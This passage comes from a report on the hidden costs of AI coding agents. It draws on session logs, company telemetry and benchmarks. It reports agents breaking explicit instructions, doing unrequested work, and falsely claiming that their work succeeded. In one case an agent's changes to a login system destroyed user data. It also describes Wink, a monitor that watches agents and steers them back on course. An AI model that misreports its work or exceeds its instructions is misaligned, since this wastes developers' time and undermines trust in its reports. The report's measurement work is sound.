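The minutes would still be estimates, and the fifth question asks people to imagine something that didn't happen. Researchers could compare the estimates with screen recordings from a small group. They could also compare the imagined refusals with real ones, though the tasks an assistant declines may be harder than average.

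## How much of a coding agent's work do users correct or throw away?

Session logs record the conversation and the agent's file edits and commands, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memory, as they do with surveys. They can trace which changes reached a commit (a saved set of changes in a project's history). The logs end at the commit, so they can't show whether anyone later reverted the code.

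### How much agent code reaches a commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of coding-agent sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had chosen to use Entire.io, a tool that records sessions and links each one to the commits it led to. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories. The September release has more than three times as many sessions, from 707 repositories.

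To measure how much agent code survives, the researchers replay the agent's file edits in order. After each edit they tag every line as either the agent's or already there, and at the end they compare the result with the commit. This gives two measures:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its last edit

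Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the developer commits 60 of the 100 that remain. The survival rate is 60%, but the efficiency is 50%, because the agent wrote 120 lines in total.

In the April release, efficiency was 44.3% and the survival rate was 50.3%. Developers deleted 42.2% of what the agents wrote, and agents or developers overwrote another 13.5%.

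When a developer moves an agent's function to another file and tidies it up, the original lines count as deleted even though the developer may have used the work. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand to see how often this happened. In 92 cases the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form, so most deleted code was discarded rather than reused.

SWE-chat also has a larger gap, which makes agents look better than they are. It omits sessions in which the developer abandons everything the agent did, because those sessions produce no commit. For example, it would not have included the session from METR's first trial in which a developer spent an hour with AI and then reverted everything.

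### Why the rise to 59.4% is hard to interpret

By September, coding efficiency had risen to 59.4%. Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page describes the data as observational, because only one system answered each prompt. A difference between agents may therefore come from differences in their users or tasks.

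People also changed how they used agents. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and "collaborative" if it wrote some but less than 99%. In April, efficiency was 59.0% for vibe coding and 38.2% for collaborative sessions, so vibe coding had a weight of about 29% in the overall figure. If that weight had grown to 50%, overall efficiency would have risen to 48.6% without any improvement in either kind of session. But a shift towards vibe coding can't explain the whole rise, since even a weight of 100% would give only 59.0%.

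Developers may also keep more vibe-coded code because they read less of it. Baumann and colleagues raise this possibility, and their security results make it more plausible. They ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each commit. In the April release, vibe-coded commits, whose code developers were most likely to keep, introduced 0.76 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.14 for collaborative commits and 0.08 for commits written entirely by people. Some of the difference may come from the type of work, because vibe-coded commits also fixed more vulnerabilities per line.

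A fairer comparison would recalculate the September figure for the original 205 repositories, separately for each agent and kind of session. It still couldn't show whether a change came from better code or from users reading the code less carefully.

### How often users push back

A developer's next message to the agent often explains why they deleted its code, which the deleted lines alone don't show. SWE-chat sorts users' objections into three kinds. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed. In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work without saying what should replace it. In a failure report, the user says that the output doesn't work.

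The published rates combine all three. In the April release, users pushed back after 39% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 5%. In the September release, the figures were 45.7% and 4.5%. Both rates were fairly stable from January to September, so the added repositories probably explain more of the difference between the releases than a change in how people reacted does.

The labelling instructions count it as a correction when the user changes the requirements partway through, such as deciding to skip the tests after all. An agent can therefore be marked as corrected even if it did exactly what the user first asked, so the figure of almost half doesn't measure how often agents were wrong.

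The labels are also rough. Baumann and colleagues used a small AI model to label the prompts because labelling each one meant reading the whole session up to that point. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, the model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. If the mistakes all went the same way, a measured rate of 45.7% could correspond to a true rate as low as 25% or as high as 67%, although some mistakes probably cancel out.

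Some pushback takes users very little time. Users often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan and was about to start work, a step that made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Someone who rejects a plan has read a page of text and has no code to undo. A developer who reports a failure has usually run the code first, and has perhaps spent an hour building on it. The rejected plan and the failure report each count as one interrupted or disputed turn.

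### What goes wrong in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what users objected to. They combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents, so their study isn't fully independent of SWE-chat. About 12,000 of the sessions took place in a code editor, and the rest used command-line agents.

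An AI model read each session and extracted episodes of "misalignment", meaning breakdowns revealed when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A further pass reduced the 29,896 candidates to 16,118, often discarding episodes because the evidence depended on actions outside the log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
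|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. Confidently wrong answers fall mostly under misreported work, faulty code and wrong diagnoses, which together cover at most 52% of episodes. Other episodes are closer to a disagreement about the task. One developer asked for pagination and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The code may have worked, but the developer apparently wanted a way to move to the next page.

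Tang and colleagues counted about one problem episode for every 20 user turns in command-line sessions, far fewer than SWE-chat's pushback rate would suggest. Their method groups several complaints about one problem into a single episode and drops doubtful cases, while SWE-chat labels every prompt separately. The failure rate in these logs therefore depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

#### False reports of success

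In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported a database error caused by a missing column.

The 22.6% share for misreported work comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. The 22.6% doesn't measure what share of success claims were false, because nobody counted the true ones. Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions.

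When a coding agent misreports its work, a developer who believes the report may skip checking it, and one who has been misled before may recheck work that is fine. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment per user turn declined, but misreported work grew as a share of the remaining misalignment. That growth was not statistically significant within either editor or command-line sessions. Some of it may reflect the increasing number of command-line sessions, where misreporting was more common.

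#### Who notices, and what it costs

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, because people who get what they want tend to move on without saying so. In 91.5% of those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3.0%.

These figures probably overstate how much correction depends on the developer, because they only count episodes in which the developer complained. If an agent writes a bad line, sees a test fail and repairs it, the developer usually doesn't complain, so the repair isn't counted. Among resolved cases of malformed commands, agents corrected themselves about 20% of the time, presumably because an error message showed what was wrong.

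In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent's changes to a login system destroyed existing user data.

The effort category covers everything from typing one annoyed sentence to losing an afternoon, so the 90.5% doesn't show that most errors required little effort. The AI model's severity labels also matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

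### Catching misbehaviour while the agent works

A second program that spots when an agent is going wrong might prevent some of this work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. An AI observer reads the record of the agent's actions so far at regular intervals. If it finds a problem, it adds a hidden message with instructions for getting the agent back on course.

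The Wink researchers first looked for problems in about 42,800 agent runs over five weeks and found at least one in 29.2% of runs. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16.0%, repeatedly misused tools in 14.0%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. No category covers code that follows the instructions but is wrong, so the 29.2% is not a rate of confidently wrong answers either.

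The agent recovered in 90.9% of cases where the observer intervened once and in 79.1% of cases where it had to intervene several times. "Recovered" means that the same misbehaviour didn't recur over the next 15 steps and that the agent made clear progress, so the final code could still be wrong. Some agents would have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the guidance arrived after the agent had corrected itself.

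Two comparisons with a control group suggest a smaller benefit. In a short test, the observer found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when it could intervene and 18.6% when it could only watch. In a 15-day experiment on half of the live traffic, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session with Wink than without it, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens.

A 4.2% reduction is useful for a system that runs in the background, but it is much smaller than you might expect from a 90.9% recovery rate. Engineers step in for many reasons that Wink doesn't address. Its corrections can also create extra turns, because an agent that has drifted from the request may stop and ask the engineer what to do. These turns count against Wink in the experiment, even if a short question prevents an hour of work on the wrong patch.

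### Estimating time from transcripts

None of these studies measures minutes lost. METR has tried to use transcripts to estimate time saved. In a February 2026 note, METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January.

Deng estimated how long each person worked with the agent on a given day by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. An AI judge read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. The time savings factor is the judge's estimate divided by the time worked, and it ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

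Deng treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, tasks the person would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. The judge's estimates also assumed a generic engineer, while the staff mostly did work they specialise in and would have been quicker. In most of the 34 cases used to test the judge, its estimates were longer than people's. Several staff members estimated their own factors, and every estimate was lower than the calculated one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also calls its similar estimate for engineers working on Codex an upper bound.

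The factor also covers only the hours people spent with Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest is 2.5 times as fast overall.

#### Turning the method round

The judge already has to separate successful requests from failed ones. It gives failed work a value of zero minutes, since an engineer working by hand wouldn't have needed to produce it. The time the person spent on the failure stays in the total, so it lowers the savings factor, but it isn't reported separately.

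The time lost to wrong answers could be reported. Suppose someone is active for 60 minutes and gets results that would have taken 180 minutes by hand, a speedup factor of 3. If 20 of the 60 minutes went to failed requests, and the agent could have declined all of them in 2 minutes, wrong answers wasted 18 minutes. Without that loss, the speedup factor would have been 4.3. The public *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, which follows Deng's method, already estimates a person's active time for each transcript.

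The judge would need better testing first. Deng didn't separately check whether it correctly distinguished success from failure, and it tended to label a session a success if the user left without complaining. It also evaluated each transcript separately, so if a user undid the work in a new session the next morning, the first session would still have counted as a success. A ten-minute window is too coarse to measure single errors, because a five-second message counts as ten minutes.

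#### Replaying a session without the mistake

Ideally, we would measure the extra work an error caused by comparing the session with the same session without the error. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built a simulator that allows an approximate version of this comparison. It extracts what the user wanted and what led them to object from a recorded session, then plays the user while a new agent attempts the same work.

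Each replay gets a score of

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the first request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user needed. If an agent meets 80% of the goals after two further messages, and the real user had sent five, it scores 0.8 × 6/3 = 1.6.

Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. The test was meant to check the simulator, but the difference in the number of messages between the two agents could also be used to estimate how much correction an error causes. Adding a third agent, told to decline at the point where the original went wrong, would allow a comparison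 between making an error and declining, which the trials lack.

The simulator isn't suited to that yet, because in about half of the replays the simulated user asked for extra work that the real one never requested. The simulator also counts messages rather than minutes, and a message that takes ten seconds to type may follow half an hour of debugging.

### When discarded code was useful and kept code was wrong

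Suppose an agent writes a 200-line script to reproduce a bug, finds the cause and fixes it by changing one line. The developer deletes the script and commits the fix. The agent's coding efficiency is 0.5%, yet it did the job well. Prototypes and temporary logging also lower coding efficiency. A developer may also ask for two versions of a page to choose between, and discard half of the code even though nothing went wrong.

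Faulty code that users keep is a bigger problem for measuring errors. The faulty line in the earlier Jira example, which went unnoticed for nine days, would have a survival rate of 100% in SWE-chat, and the session would contain no pushback.

Survival also counts every line equally. Removing 400 unwanted lines can take a single command, while one wrong line in an otherwise good patch can take an afternoon to find. A company that used survival to estimate repair time would wrongly conclude that the first case took longer to fix than the second. Survival is better suited to measuring how much of the agent's output developers find worth keeping.

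### Counting the minutes in one session

One session that Tang and colleagues quote shows how counting minutes could work. A developer's website failed to build on Netlify, a hosting service, and the developer pasted in the error messages, which named specific files, including one with a variable that the code never used. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the current project and blamed outdated Netlify settings. This pointed the developer towards clearing the cache and adding placeholder files. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors, because the files did exist.

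The paper gives no times for this session, so the ones here are invented.

| Time | What happens | Developer's work | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The agent gives the wrong diagnosis | | |
| 14:02–14:13 | The developer clears the cache and adds placeholder files | 11 min | |
| 14:13–14:19 | The build runs | | 6 min |
| 14:19–14:21 | The developer reads the errors and pastes them in again | 2 min | |
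| Later | The developer removes the placeholder files | 3 min | |
| Total | | 16 min | 6 min |

If the agent had reported at 14:02 that it couldn't find the cause, the developer would have had the same errors to fix then as at 14:21, and the same choice between asking again and opening the file. The wrong diagnosis therefore took 16 minutes of work and up to 6 minutes of waiting.

Existing ways of measuring time would handle this badly. SWE-chat's session time excludes any gap of more than two minutes between logged actions by the user or the agent, so it would omit the whole stretch from 14:02 to 14:21. With Deng's ten-minute windows, the messages at 14:00 and 14:21 would give a total of 20 minutes. That is close to the right answer only by luck, because the window from 14:10 to 14:20 would count as zero even though the developer was still following the false lead.

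Researchers could now try a better count on real sessions. According to SALT-NLP's *Dataset Card for SWE-chat*, the data include a timestamp for each entry and a pushback label for each user prompt. Researchers could first measure the time between each failure report and the agent's previous reply. They would then have to read a sample by hand, because a complaint may refer to an answer from several turns earlier.

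The hardest part would be deciding what developers were doing during gaps in the logs. The log of the Netlify session might be blank for 19 minutes whether the developer was clearing the cache, thinking about the error or eating lunch. Counting every gap in full would give an upper estimate, and dropping the long ones would give a lower one. Screen recordings from a few dozen developers, like those in METR's first trial, could show where the real figure tends to fall between the two, although they can't show whether an inactive developer is thinking about the bug.

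## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged?

Session logs end at the commit, but telemetry from companies and open-source projects can track the code through review and into use. This telemetry counts pull requests, comments, reverts and releases but rarely hours of work, so it is better for identifying who does the extra work than for measuring how long it takes.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

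In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in the last month of the records, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

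To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in a developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same (a difference-in-differences design). Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, given how heavily developers were using it by April 2026. The average effect since adoption is smaller because the gain grew with use, and estimates of it ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the method. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so other companies may gain less.

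The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces to meet the target would have shrunk it. The number of features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the number of routine changes. Both findings suggest that developers weren't simply gaming the target, but they don't show how much the extra code was worth.

### Who reads the code

The company's pull request volume reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers reached only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

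Because the volume tripled, there were large changes in the counts that these shares don't show. The table converts the shares to rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| Did not review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This pattern is consistent with reviewers running out of time, although an approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

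AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably didn't come from repairing faulty code. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase in volume, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. These are elapsed hours, much of which were probably spent waiting.

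This extra work comes from the amount of code and doesn't necessarily mean the code is worse, but a reviewer with twice as much code to review is less likely to catch a wrong answer.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When pull requests were written without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny. Some of the projects may have had nobody else to review the code, and contributors may have used AI mainly for simple changes.

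### What reverts miss

If weaker review had let through many more serious errors, the company should have reverted more of its changes. He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, and that their share of a developer's own pull requests did not increase after the developer adopted AI. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence about the number of errors.

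The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall even when developers make more reverts, because the total number of pull requests can grow faster. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. A developer who used to make 2 reverts in every 100 pull requests would now make 2.8 in 180. The share would fall from 2% to 1.6%, although the developer would make 40% more reverts.

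The measure also counts pull requests that undo earlier work, not ones that were later undone. It therefore attributes each revert to the person who made it, who may have had nothing to do with the faulty code. AI-authored pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, but this mostly reflects how people carry out reverts. It doesn't mean that AI code was less likely to need reverting.

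Many errors never lead to a revert. Engineers often "fix forward", which means leaving the faulty change in place and adding another that corrects it. They may have little choice if the change altered a database or colleagues have since built on it. Coding agents probably make fixing forward more attractive because they can write a small correction in minutes, so reverts could become rarer even if errors didn't. Other errors are never traced to the change that caused them. In the Jira example, the colleague who corrected the identifier nine days later would probably have recorded the correction as an ordinary bug fix.

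He and colleagues also looked for such fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other pull requests. But they also opened a new feature there 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test covered only fixes by the same author in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, so it would have missed a colleague's correction or one made a month later.

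Less reassuringly, the researchers also found that at April 2026 usage, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Fixes rose from an average of 2.9 per developer per month to about 7.5, which is 2.3 more than the 5.2 expected if they had grown as fast as pull requests overall. The extra fixes could be debugging work caused by wrong answers, if they repaired errors in new AI code, or a benefit of AI, if they repaired old bugs that nobody had found time for. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, which may account for some of the increase.

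For a better test, researchers could trace each fix to the pull request that last changed the repaired lines, then compare how often AI-written and human-written changes needed repair, whoever made the fix. This would still miss some errors of omission, because a missing check leaves no faulty line to trace. The test would also need to cover a longer period. The AI-authored share rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI code had been in use for only a few months.

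### Work that moves to maintainers

In open-source projects, the person who saves time with AI often doesn't know the person who checks the result. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happened when GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as C# and Java, from a year before the release to a year after. They also followed 1,699 individual contributors.

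Projects in the supported languages received more code. Contributors also added 2.4% more commits to pull requests after submitting them, which the researchers treat as a sign of rework. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Core contributors, the quarter who had been most active beforehand, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

The researchers couldn't see who used Copilot, so anything else that affected Python projects differently from C# projects could have influenced the results. The 2.4% rise in rework is also small, and authors sometimes add commits without a reviewer asking for them. Doing 6.5% more reviews may not take enough time to explain a 19% drop in commits, unless each review also took longer. The tool was an early version of line completion, so the percentages are weak evidence about coding agents. But the study does show how a trial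 could miss the extra reviewing. If researchers had timed only the newcomers, they would have recorded only a gain.

Xu and colleagues also describe a more recent case, from cURL, an open-source tool for transferring data. In January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' attention without producing useful findings. These wrong answers wasted time without anyone merging any code. If a report takes five minutes to generate and an hour to disprove, 20 false reports take their senders 100 minutes and the maintainers 20 hours. Like a developer who leaves missed errors to colleagues, the sender has a much lower break-even accuracy than the project as a whole.

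### Code that becomes harder to change

Developers have to work with merged code for as long as it stays in use, even if it contains no errors. Before the company study, some of the same researchers examined this in open-source projects that adopted Cursor (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*). They found 806 such projects by searching GitHub for Cursor's configuration files, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had none.

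In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30%, and the measured complexity of the code rose by 42%. Both of these increases lasted longer than the gain in lines added.

Much of this came from the projects getting bigger. When the researchers controlled for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, which aren't necessarily errors, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI leaves projects with more code to maintain than that it makes each line worse.

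The added complexity probably explains only part of the lost speed. According to He, Miller and colleagues, complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings would have had to increase about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think it very plausible that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it, and they still found a gain in months when developers were updating their Cursor settings. If wrong answers caused the frustration, they would have contributed to the loss of the gain, but repositories don't record why developers stop using a tool. Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so their developers may have had more reason to be frustrated than users of current agents.

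Logs from code editors provide some indirect evidence about repair. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the activity of 800 users of JetBrains editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used the JetBrains AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half had never used it.

| Average change per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
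| Deletions, including undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Over two years, the trend for non-users adds up to about 11 fewer debugging sessions a month, while AI users debugged about as often as before. AI users may have had more errors to find, or more code to debug. Deletions also rose faster among AI users, even relative to how much they typed, but most deletions in an editor happen before the code reaches a commit. Sergeyuk and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these differences. The non-users may have used ChatGPT in a browser, which these logs wouldn't record.

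In a separate survey of 62 developers, half said AI hadn't changed how often they edited their code. The survey and the logs covered different people, so this doesn't prove that developers fail to notice the extra deletions.

### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to test whether writing more code with AI leads to more released software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active exactly a year earlier, partly because many developers active at the same time as the adopters may have been using AI privately. Together, line completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone raised the number of commits by about 180%. But the number of projects that developers contributed to rose by only 50%, and the number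 of releases by 30%.

The effect shrinks at almost every step between writing code and releasing it.

| Increase after adoption | Line completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The release figures are the least certain, because most developers had made no releases before adopting AI and so dropped out of that comparison. The estimate was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of two other tools.

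Another widely reported result comes from Jellyfish, whose data cover more than 700 companies. Engineers at companies with the highest AI adoption merged an average of 2.2 pull requests a week, compared with 1.12 at companies with low adoption, according to Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*. But these companies may have differed before they had AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using AI, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would have made that existing difference look like an effect of AI.

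Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases mainly to the work that people still do, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. In their economic model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, so extra code is of limited use without more human work. Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, fit this explanation. The company's records of 28 million workflows, as reported by O'Reilly, show intense activity in feature branches, where developers work on changes before merging them, but flat or declining activity in the main code.

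However, a shortage of reviewers can lead to less checking rather than fewer merges. At the company with the doubled target, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The company avoided a larger backlog by letting more code through without human review.

Errors alone are unlikely to account for most of the gap between commits, which rose to 2.8 times their earlier level, and releases, which rose to 1.3 times. If each release still needs the same number of useful commits, 1.5 of every 2.8 commits, or 54%, would have to be repairs or other work that added nothing to a release. That seems too high. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes rose from about 14% of pull requests to about 20%, and some of those fixes dealt with old bugs. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of developers differ and many repairs aren't labeled as bug fixes.

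Extra code of little value is a stronger candidate. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Total ratings for new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them. An app that nobody uses can also be free of errors, so a lack of users doesn't measure the cost of wrong answers.

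Part of the gap may come from how releases are counted. A team that publishes an update every two weeks will probably keep to that schedule even if each update contains three times as many improvements. Its commits would triple without any increase in releases, even if there were no errors or wasted work. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what each release contained and how much of the work behind it was repair.

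### Churn and delivery stability

Churn includes some of the corrections that revert counts miss. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, compares churn across years, and its figures often appear in arguments about AI. But a rise from one year to the next isn't enough to conclude that AI caused it. Churn can also rise when teams start new projects, because developers tend to rewrite new code more often than old code. Developers may also change how often they commit, which changes how much churn a tool can measure.

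Comparing agent-written code with human-written code is more informative than comparing code from different years. He et al. cite a study by Popescu et al., which found that agent-written code in open-source projects churns more than human-written code. But people may give agents different kinds of work, and may rewrite agents' code to suit their own style.

*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post updated in October 2026, summarises DORA's annual findings on the speed and stability of software delivery. In 2024, each 25-percentage-point increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in delivery throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. In 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still lower stability.

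The repeated link with instability deserves some weight, but it has several possible explanations. AI may introduce errors, or teams may release more changes at once and have more trouble finding which one failed. Teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI and skip tests. Comparing teams in a survey isn't enough to separate these explanations, and the percentages can't be converted into hours of repair.

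The same post cites telemetry that Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption completed 21% more tasks, merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. If Faros counted all three on the same basis, these teams had 10% fewer bugs per task and 45% fewer per pull request. The amount of repair work depends on the total number of bugs and how long each takes to fix. Someone deciding whether to use an AI answer needs to compare the number of bugs per task with the number that people would have introduced by hand.

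### Counting the cost of an outage

An outage that a company traced to a particular AI-written change would be the clearest example of a missed error. The Amazon outages mentioned earlier aren't good examples, because "AI-assisted changes" could mean anything from faulty AI code to correct AI code that an engineer deployed badly. A hypothetical outage can at least show what a company would need to count.

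Suppose an agent rewrites the code that retries failed requests in a payment service, and accidentally removes the retry limit. An AI reviewer finds nothing wrong, and a colleague approves the change without comment. Twelve days later a bank's system slows down, the service floods it with repeated requests, and some customers pay twice.

| Work | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Four engineers restore the service in 1.5 hours | 6 |
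| Two engineers spend three hours finding the cause | 6 |
| One engineer writes and tests a new limit | 1 |
| Support staff refund the duplicate payments | 8 |
| Six people attend a one-hour meeting about the outage | 6 |
| Total | 27 |

Telemetry from the code repository would show one small bug fix and no revert. It would not show the refunds, because support staff don't record their work there.

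If the agent had declined, the developer would have spent an hour writing the change by hand instead of ten minutes on the agent's version. Each such change the agent gets right saves 50 minutes, so it would take about 32 successes to make up for this failure.

But people also forget to limit retries. Suppose the agent causes an outage like this once in 200 changes, and a developer working by hand does so once in 500. The agent's outages would then take an average of 8.1 minutes per change, and the developer's 3.2. The difference of about five minutes is a tenth of the time the agent saves, so using it would still be worthwhile. If the agent caused an outage once in 25 changes, it would lose more time than it saved. A company needs both failure rates to know which situation it is in, and it can't get them from an account of a single outage.

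## Do coding benchmarks charge for wrong answers?

Most coding benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers. On SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks, an agent gets zero whether it submits a wrong patch or no patch. Such a benchmark would favour an assistant that always answers over one that declines hard tasks, even though declining saved developers more time in the earlier example.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

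OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how SWE-bench tests a coding agent. Each task comes from an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project have already fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the files without seeing the tests. The grader runs two groups of tests on the edited code. Tests in one group fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix, so they check whether the agent solved the issue. Tests in the other group pass before and after that fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

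A patch scores zero if it is empty, changes the wrong function, or solves the issue but breaks something unrelated. The score doesn't reflect how long a developer would need to recover from each of these failures.

The tasks are also short. The developers who screened them estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. In the earlier example, the break-even accuracy rose to 86% when the task took only 15 minutes by hand. A small patch may be quicker to check than that example assumed, but it is still odd for a benchmark with so many quick fixes not to penalize wrong answers.

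### Why this rewards guessing

If a benchmark gives one point for a passing patch and zero otherwise, an agent whose patch has a 10% chance of passing earns an average of 0.1 points by submitting it and nothing by declining. It should therefore submit the patch, and the same is true at 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that under right-or-wrong grading, declining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The paper compares this grading to an exam on which a blank answer earns no more than a wrong one.

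Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". If AI companies use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, they will tend to favor models that guess. The paper's examples are mostly factual questions, such as a person's birthday. Coding agents face the same incentive to guess, but the paper doesn't test how many bad patches that incentive causes.

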